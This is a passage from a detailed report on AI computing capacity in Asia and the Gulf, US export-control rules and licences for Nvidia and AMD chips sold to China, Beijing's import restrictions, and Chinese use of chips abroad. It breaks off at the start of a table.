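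The government's part has moved fastest. The government planned a first batch of 13,000 GPUs and pays cloud companies to buy and run them. NHN operates 6,120 B200s for the programme and Kakao operates 2,040, which together make up more than 60% of the first batch. NHN keeps about 1,536 more for its own use. Researchers and Korean AI companies that win an allocation can use the programme's chips. SK Telecom's cluster, Haein, works more like an ordinary cloud. The Korean developer Upstage rents about 500 of Haein's roughly 1,000 B200s.

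The largest Korean proposal is much less certain. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre of up to 3 gigawatts in the south-west, costing up to $35 billion, and estimates that it could provide 5 million H100e. That would be about 140 times the computing power of all the Korean clusters known to be running, but the estimate is based only on the promised power and a completion date of 2028.

### India

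Yotta, a data-centre company, runs the largest Indian cluster with a reliable count. Its parent company told US regulators in November 2025 that all 8,192 of Yotta's H100s were operating. The Indian developer Sarvam has rented 4,096 of them to train models in Indian languages.

Yotta has ordered or announced far more chips than it is confirmed to have installed. Its parent company had another 2,048 H200s and 8,192 B200s on order, but it withdrew its US share registration in January 2026, and neither order is confirmed as installed. Yotta then announced 20,736 B300s at Greater Noida, near Delhi, for August 2026. In October the index still listed them as announced. If the B300s arrive, Yotta will have about 60,000 H100e, seven times its confirmed total.

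India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years. The mission works mostly through subsidies, paying part of the bill when Indian researchers and start-ups rent chips from approved companies. By early 2026, officials counted more than 38,000 GPUs available to rent. That total combines chips from several makers and generations, and includes chips that Yotta and other providers also report.

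Reliance, the energy and telecom group, plans a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Epoch AI estimates that it would hold 450,000 GB200s, or 1.1 million H100e, by 2027. Epoch AI based this estimate on the planned power and an assumed chip type, so it is not evidence that Reliance has bought that many chips.

### Taiwan and smaller holders

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and its companies assemble many of the servers, but almost all of this hardware leaves the island. Taiwan's public supercomputing centre, NCHC, opened Nano4, a system with 1,760 H200s, in July 2026 and added 144 GB200s as a free trial in September. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn has announced a cluster of 10,000 GB300s, which would have about 12 times Nano4's computing power.

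The largest single operating site in the table's Asian rows outside the Gulf may be in Armenia. The cloud company Firebird opened it in August 2026 with 6,144 B200s, or 15,400 H100e. SoftBank and NHN each have more computing power in total, but split it across at least two clusters. Singapore's national centre has fewer than 2,000 Hopper GPUs. The larger commercial sites in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia matter mainly because some serve Chinese companies.

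### What is running in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has the largest announced project in Asia outside China. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, May 2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

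By early December 2026, G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of capacity, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the full campus. The buildings were only entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. There is no public evidence yet that they are serving users.

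The 35,000 GB300s that G42 is known to be installing will not fill the two buildings. They need about 109 megawatts, assuming 3.1 kilowatts each. That rate is based on Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, which expects 84 megawatts to supply about 27,000 new Nvidia GPUs. A full 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 GB300s, or 160,000 H100e.

The same rate gives 800,000 H100e for 1 gigawatt and 4 million for 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 million and 20 million. Its estimates are higher largely because it assumes completion in 2029 and 2030, when new chips should do much more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI calls these estimates very rough, and the larger one is four times Google's whole stock at the end of 2025.

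The planned 5 gigawatts may also end up divided among several clusters. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to finish the first phase on its present site and spread the rest across the country, with air defences and some underground halls, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. G42 replied that the work was going as planned.

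Other computing power in the UAE is already running. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there (about 7,000 H100e) and US licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 (about 19,000 H100e). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman.

Humain's projects are at different stages. Its first AMD chips, MI355Xs, were serving customers by September 2026, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), which doesn't give a chip count. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and 1 gigawatt in total by 2030. Humain's first Nvidia phase is to have 18,000 GB300s, and the company has spoken of eventually having up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. Deliveries for the 84-megawatt expansion should begin in late 2026 with Blackwell chips and continue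 in 2027 with their successor, Vera Rubin, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

Humain and the developer DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, only in September (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October Humain was still seeking a contractor for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, a contract worth about $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Neither site can have added running chips by the end of 2026.

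### What Washington asks of Gulf buyers

Chip sales to the Gulf came with political terms. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement did not set out those requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the companies comply.

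A rule of July 2026 made buying much easier in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

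The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the US government must decide within 30 days. BIS also promises to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an investment company in the UAE. Bans on particular users and uses, such as certain military ones, still apply to everyone.

Unusually, G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep G42's exemption if they have not become US companies by the April deadline. The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company would involve. Nor does it specify whether a customer that only rents computing time is an end user, which matters a good deal for a campus built for tenants. The 35,000-chip ceiling no longer limits G42's imports, at least until April.

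Saudi Arabia has no such list. In November 2026, a further US rule restored licence requirements for the groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Humain's first phase and its expansion total 45,000 Nvidia chips, 10,000 more than the November 2025 approval covers. Humain will need further approval to carry out the whole plan, unless it already has it or its American customer imports some of the chips under the customer's own licence.

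### Europe has larger running clusters

Europe's largest running clusters are larger than any with a published size in Japan, South Korea, India or Taiwan. The British cloud company Nscale operates more than 12,600 GB300s at Sines in Portugal, equal to 31,500 H100e, which it rents to Microsoft. Germany's JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich, has almost twice as many chips but less computing power, because its 23,536 GH200s belong to the older Hopper generation. The French developer Mistral was installing 13,800 GB300s near Paris, which would exceed both in computing power.

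Even Mistral's cluster would have well under half the computing power estimated for Horinger. Europe and the rest of Asia both have a few clusters in the tens of thousands of H100e and plans for sites 10 or 20 times larger.

### Why they hold so little

Companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India have ordered far fewer leading chips than American companies, and export rules explain very little of the difference. The United States requires no licence for ordinary sales of these chips to the four countries, so their companies can order the same hardware as American ones.

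Lack of electricity is not yet the main reason either. SoftBank's whole published stock needs at most about 25 megawatts, including cooling. Even South Korea's 260,000 GPUs would need about 800 megawatts at Humain's power use per GPU, roughly 5% of the 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in Asia outside China. Power would become a limit at the scale of the largest plans. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

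Money matters more, at least in India. If each Blackwell chip costs $50,000 including its share of a server, the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget would buy 24,000 chips. Alibaba spent almost 15 times that budget on capex in six months of 2026. South Korea's full programme would cost about $13 billion at the same price, which the country's largest companies could afford. SoftBank's parent group also has ample capital, and has put a large part of it into OpenAI and data centres in the United States.

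The best explanation is that none of these countries has an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI alone used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 25 times the published running total for the four countries. When people in Tokyo or Mumbai use ChatGPT, they create demand for OpenAI's suppliers but do little to increase a local company's chip stock. A local developer with few users lacks the revenue to buy a large cluster and doesn't get enough requests to keep it busy.

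A shortage of chips could instead be holding back local developers. Naver's 4,000 B200s weaken that argument, since they have almost five times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. They don't refute it, because SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's total stock in early 2025 amounts to nearly three times the computing power of Naver's cluster.

### Local models or foreign tenants

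Most of the running clusters in Japan, South Korea, India and Taiwan serve local users. SoftBank and Naver train their own models, Sarvam rents half of Yotta's H100s, and public systems such as ABCI 3.0 and Nano4 mainly serve researchers. Many of these users run small experiments or adapt existing models.

The largest sites planned in the Gulf depend much more on foreign tenants. OpenAI is the main user of Stargate UAE, although Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could also give every government agency and commercial institution in the country access to leading models. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expansion are for one unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 16,000 of the 27,000 GPUs. Humain has also named xAI, now part of SpaceX,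 as the first customer for a planned data centre of about 500 megawatts. Humain's AMD chips serve customers in the kingdom and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*.

The UAE has its own model developers, but they have needed far fewer chips than the campus is meant to hold. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, on up to 4,096 A100s (1,300 H100e) rented from Amazon.

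## How export rules and licences decide who can buy chips

Before a Chinese company can buy Nvidia's stronger chips, the US Commerce Department must license the sale and China's planning agency must approve the import. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. By November, press reports accounted for only tens of thousands of them in mainland China. About 600,000 Nvidia chips were in storage in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

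### How a rule catches a chip

BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, rates each chip by its total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The number format usually doesn't change the rating. For example, an H100 rates 15,840 in either 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

In October 2023, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which divides this rating by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, a chipmaker could have sold several small chips, each below the performance limit, for the customer to join together.

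A data-centre chip needs US permission to go to China if it reaches any of these levels:

- performance of 4,800 or more, at any density
- performance of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- performance of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

An exporter of the weaker chips in this range can notify BIS and wait for its answer. The stronger chips need a full licence, which BIS normally refused until January 2026.

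| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | Performance | Die area | Density | Memory bandwidth | Over the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,980 × 8 | 15,840 | 814 mm² | 19.5 | 3.35 TB/s | Yes |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | 4 TB/s | No |
| H200 | 1,980 × 8 | 15,840 | 814 mm² | 19.5 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the performance allowed by the highest limit. The H20 is below all three limits, but if it were 1.4% faster, it would reach 2,400 and need permission. Nvidia used the same large die as in the H100 and disabled most of its computing power, which kept the density low. None of the limits covers memory, so the H20 could keep its high memory bandwidth.

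### The chip that each rule left available

| Date | What changed | Best Nvidia chip that China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No limit on AI chips | A100 |
| October 2022 | Limit on fast chips with fast links | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on performance and density | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Weaker graphics cards |
| July 2025 | US promises H20 licences | H20 |
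| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences | H200 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops licensed shipments | Graphics cards below the limits |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its performance score was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links running at exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result as the A800, and later turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore buy chips with all of the originals' computing power.

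In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about link bandwidth, which ended sales of both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would also need a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s and parts it could no longer sell.

In July, three months after the ban, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August, the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Hardly any sales followed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia earned about $50 million from it in the next quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

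### What an H200 licence requires

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) summarises the rule that followed, which provides for case-by-case review of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The MI325X is just under the performance limit at about 20,800, while Nvidia's B200 is well over it at 36,000.

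Licence applicants must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, though the order can be conditional on BIS granting the licence. The Chinese customer must promise not to use the chips for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* argues that BIS has no clear way to check these promises.

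Exporters also have to certify that their sales to China won't cause a shortage in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, expected this condition to keep the number of licences down because memory chips were already scarce. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips in the following four months, so any effect was modest.

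A limit on volume may have mattered more. A chip's shipments to China cannot exceed half its shipments to American customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents in total. BIS's approvals had reached 98% of that number by 11 May. If the estimate is about right, BIS had almost no room left to approve more. But the match could be a coincidence, because CNAS had to estimate American sales and an MI325X counts as more than one H200.

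The government collects its 25% share as an import duty, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, so the company must bring them into the United States and pay the duty before sending them to China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. On a $27,000 chip, the duty would be up to $6,750.

### The licence table

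Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Commerce Department must give them to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committees on request, as Rep. Meeks's office noted when two senior Democrats demanded the H200 records. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the export control law.

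The table covers requests to sell 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 of those chips, or 26%, by 11 May. Most approvals were for 75,000 chips or fewer. That looks like a cap on each licensed buyer, but a large company can have several buyers among its subsidiaries. ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000 chips across their units.

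| Parent company | Requested | Approved by 11 May | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Included in "all others" | 150,000 | 17% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 2,298,210 | 457,868 | 52% |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 100% |

The figures for each company's requests come from Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). The approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD also appear in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. For each of Tencent, Baidu and BYD, Caixin lists the same number of chips requested and approved. Either these companies asked only for what they knew they could get, or Caixin listed some approvals as requests.

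These chips were licensed, but a licence does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver them. If all 879,868 had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about 880,000 H100e, nearly twice the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China had from all earlier legal imports. AMD's chips would make the total somewhat higher.

### Whether the caps spread chips more evenly

The caps probably spread chips more evenly than demand would have, mainly by reducing Alibaba's share. Alibaba accounted for 28% of the chips requested but only 9% of those approved. If BIS had cut every request by the same proportion, Alibaba would have received about 242,000 chips and Tencent only 38,000.

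Requests are an unreliable measure of demand, though. A purchase order that depends on a licence commits the buyer to little, so a company that expects its request to be cut has reason to ask for more than it needs. Two suppliers may also have applied to sell to the same customer, which would count the same demand twice.

H20 sales in 2024 are a better comparison, because Chinese companies could then buy as many H20s as Nvidia could supply. Omdia estimates that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, together equal to more than 40% of H20 sales. Their combined share of the 2026 approvals is 34%. ByteDance's spending has grown much faster than Tencent's since 2024, so without caps ByteDance would probably have bought considerably more chips than Tencent.

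Some of the approved buyers are data-centre operators, and the table doesn't identify their customers. An operator could rent all of its 75,000 chips to ByteDance or Alibaba, and the chips would still count as the operator's. The shares listed for the large internet companies are therefore the minimum they could have used. The undercount could be large, because more than half of the approved chips were for companies other than the five in the table.

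The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. If that is right, some of the intended recipients could be uncertain even where the table names a buyer. However, the committee calls the fronts only "possible", and Mast opposes the sales.

### Beijing's import approvals

Almost no H200s reached China for months after the January rule. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By then BIS had approved at least 879,868 chips, and it continued to approve more. A unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE was among the newest buyers.

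Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s after the January rule, according to Forkast, which cites Reuters. But China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, restricted purchases by deciding on each one individually. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, and that they should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. That would be less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved.

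The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about that many. Beijing thus divided the chips even more evenly among companies than Washington did, since the largest known deliveries were all about the same size. Each was less than a tenth of what ByteDance or Tencent had licences to buy.

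Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November, pending permission to cross the border. Running them in Hong Kong would take about 870 megawatts, at 1.45 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and the cooling, and Tom's Hardware reports that the city cannot supply enough power.

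For comparison, 600,000 H100e is a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted in mainland China at the end of 2025. Whether the Hong Kong chips count as being in China depends partly on the definition. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington considers the chips to have arrived already, while Beijing considers them not yet to have entered the mainland. A count of running computing power would exclude them until they are installed.

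Prices on the mainland show how scarce H200s were there, even while hundreds of thousands were in storage across the border. At the end of October a seller offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. This works out to more than 750,000 yuan (about $110,000) per chip, including its share of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. Although the first figure is only an asking price and the second comes from a very small purchase, both are far above the roughly $27,000 per chip that Forkast reports for the orders placed with Nvidia.

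### The allowance of 100,000

In August the Financial Times reported that each company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 chips. The committee's table instead lists 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, repeats the 100,000 figure and says most of the allowance must stay outside the mainland.

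The simplest explanation is that 100,000 was a rough figure for a typical buyer. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the US government had licensed about ten companies by May. If ten companies shared 879,868 chips, the average would be about 88,000. A source could also have rounded up from the usual block of 75,000, without knowing that some groups had more than one block.

The two figures may also cover different chips, since the table includes AMD's and the Financial Times was writing about the H200. If a third of Tencent's 150,000 were AMD chips, for example, its H200 allowance would be 100,000. BIS could also have changed individual licences between May and August. The table is the better evidence for the position on 11 May because it comes from government records.

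Neither number is a good estimate of what a company received. Adding 150,000 H200s to ByteDance's stock based on its licences would have overstated the known mainland deliveries by 140,000.

### Nvidia's sales and their end

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips and systems to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report. Dividing by the price of an H200 gives a number of chips:

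$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

The number could be somewhat lower. If Nvidia added the whole 25% duty to its price, each chip would have cost about $34,000 and the total would be 71,000. The total would also be lower if part of the revenue came from complete servers. A reasonable range is 70,000 to 90,000 chips, or 8% to 10% of those BIS had approved by May. Kessler described earlier shipments as very few, so this quarter probably accounts for most of the H200s that Nvidia has sold to China under licence.

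Nvidia probably still owned many of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they are worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales in the quarter, so most of them can't have been part of those sales. Tom's Hardware had also reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

The sales figure is higher than the known deliveries. If "several" internet companies means four or five, they received 40,000 to 50,000 chips in total. The remaining chips may have gone to smaller buyers, or Nvidia may have sold them to server makers that had not yet delivered them. Reuters' sources also mention small quantities that entered the mainland through intermediaries.

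On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and expected no revenue from them in the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Beijing's refusal to admit large numbers of chips could by itself explain the halt, but no public evidence confirms that it was the reason.

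### A forecast that depended on Beijing

Erich Grunewald had forecast that H200s would supply about 60% of the AI computing power China acquired in 2026, which was reasonable given what the US government was prepared to allow. If China had received all 880,000 approved chips, and they had made up 60% of the total, its other acquisitions would have been about 590,000 H100e.

If other sources supply the same 590,000, the 89,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would make up only 13% of the total. The share may be even lower, because China's other acquisitions in 2026 could well exceed 590,000. Huawei's 910Cs alone came to 460,000 H100e in 2025.

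If the chips in Hong Kong count as acquired, adding 600,000 H200s to the other 590,000 H100e would bring the H200s' share to just over half, close to Grunewald's figure. That figure would then have been nearly right as a forecast of chips exported, but wrong by a factor of four or more as a forecast of chips that Chinese companies can use.

### Graphics cards below the limits

Chinese companies can still buy chips that are too weak to need a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $11,700 per card, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

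A chip with a performance rating below 4,800 counts as at most 0.3 H100e, because the H100 is rated at 15,840. All 3 million cards would therefore provide at most about 900,000 H100e, roughly as much as the H200s and AMD chips that BIS approved. Their computing power would also cost more, at $39,000 or more per H100e compared with $27,000 for an H200.

Nvidia can't make nearly enough of the cards to fill China's orders. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported in October that the company might fill only 5% to 10% of them, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or at most 90,000 H100e. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the share at 1% of $70 billion, which would pay for about 60,000 cards, or at most 18,000 H100e.

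The orders are good evidence that Chinese companies want Nvidia's products even when the products are weak. But they are a poor guide to future chip stocks, because companies often order more than they need when they expect a supplier to deliver only a fraction of what they order.

### The case for withholding chips

Those who argue for refusing sales start from how much less computing power Huawei produces than Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and 2% by 2027. The 5% figure is plausible. Epoch AI counted 3 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by late 2025, equal to 7.5 million H100e, and its estimate for Huawei's 910Cs that year is 6% of that total.

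If the difference is that large, American sales could determine how much computing power China has. The chips that BIS approved by May have nearly twice the computing power of all the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* compares CNAS's limit of 900,000 H200-equivalents with OpenAI's computing power in October 2025, which was equivalent to about 1.1 million H200s. Washington was prepared to let all Chinese companies together buy about four-fifths of the computing power that the largest American AI developer had.

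Opponents also cite China's chip shortage as a sign that the controls work. The House Select Committee on China (2025) pointed to a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing the capacity of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, to put Huawei's orders first. A buyer that is short of chips gains more from each imported chip than one with plenty of alternatives.

The public evidence for the military argument is weaker. The House Foreign Affairs Committee stresses that the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The list restricts Pentagon contracts, not chip purchases, and being on it does not show what either company would do with an H200. Still, a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a military model, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell which it is training.

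Selling H200s abroad can also reduce supply for American customers, because the chips need advanced memory that is in short supply. In the extreme case of the Hong Kong stockpile, 600,000 idle chips have about 70% of the computing power that CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025.

### The case for selling

Huang argued that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and that the United States benefits if they use American chips and software. If they cannot buy Nvidia's products, he argued, they will learn to use Huawei's, and Huawei will earn the money to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. His best-known evidence was Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which he said had fallen from 95% to zero.

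Some Chinese developers have changed suppliers. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek plans its largest known installation with Huawei. A developer that has rewritten its software for Ascend has less reason to return to Nvidia, so Nvidia could keep losing sales even after the controls end.

The events of 2026 weaken Huang's argument, however, because the US allowed the sales and China still kept most of the chips out. US controls alone therefore can't have caused the drop in Nvidia's market share, and lifting them did not reverse it. Licences can keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software only if the Chinese government lets the chips in.

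Nvidia also does not seem to need the revenue from licensed sales to China to stay ahead. It reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or 2%, of that. The US government's 25% share of those sales would be at most $600 million.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. That appears to be true now, since DeepSeek may have to wait more than a year for its order, so the near-term evidence favours withholding chips. The argument for selling them is mainly that, over five or ten years, imports could reduce investment in Chinese chips, as Huang expected, provided that Beijing did not protect its industry in other ways.

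### Why Beijing prefers its own chips

The history of the US rules gives Chinese officials a strong argument that a company building its products around Nvidia's chips can't know whether it will be able to buy more. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for less than a year before the US government banned it. The H20 was on sale for little more than a year before the government stopped sales with a letter to Nvidia. Nvidia then ended its H200 shipments within about three months of the first large deliveries.

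Limiting imports also gives Chinese chipmakers customers while their products are still inferior. Beijing allows some H200s for training, where Nvidia's chips and software have the greatest advantage, and reserves as much inference as possible for Chinese processors. Tencent also considers domestic chips better suited to inference than to training, although it has to follow the government's policy too.

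Huawei and its rivals may or may not be able to make enough chips to replace the imports. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies pay several times Nvidia's price for H200s on the mainland. They could once avoid both governments' limits by renting chips abroad, but a US rule of November 2026 now restricts that too.

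## Chips used abroad and chips smuggled into China

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies were using about 1.03 million H100e in data centres outside mainland China at the end of 2025, more than they had from any other single source. Central estimates of the computing power smuggled into China by then range from 450,000 to 660,000 H100e. These estimates are very uncertain because foreign data centres rarely name their customers and smugglers keep their sales secret. Renting chips abroad was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026, when a US rule began to require licences for large arrangements. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence has been illegal since 2022.

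### Leasing, renting and local partners

A Chinese company can lease space in a foreign data centre and install its own servers, as ByteDance does in China. It can also rent servers from a foreign cloud company, such as Oracle, which owns the chips and sells computing time. Or a local partner can buy a whole cluster after the Chinese company has signed a contract to use it. The Chinese company then has nearly as much control as an owner, but the chips belong to the partner.

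Since November 2023, US law has required a licence to supply restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not lease an empty hall in Malaysia and fill it with new H100s unless BIS licensed the sale. But it could rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

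The status of Chinese subsidiaries became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes the subsidiaries' status as ambiguous for almost a year afterwards. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to them. BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define the term.

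### Johor and the other known sites

The most important known location for chips used abroad is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where Oracle provides a cluster for ByteDance. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of remote access. Neither company publishes how many chips the cluster contains.

ByteDance has also worked with smaller suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, were planning to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. These would provide 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's Horinger campus had in August.

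| Chinese user | Supplier | Location | Chips | H100e | Status |
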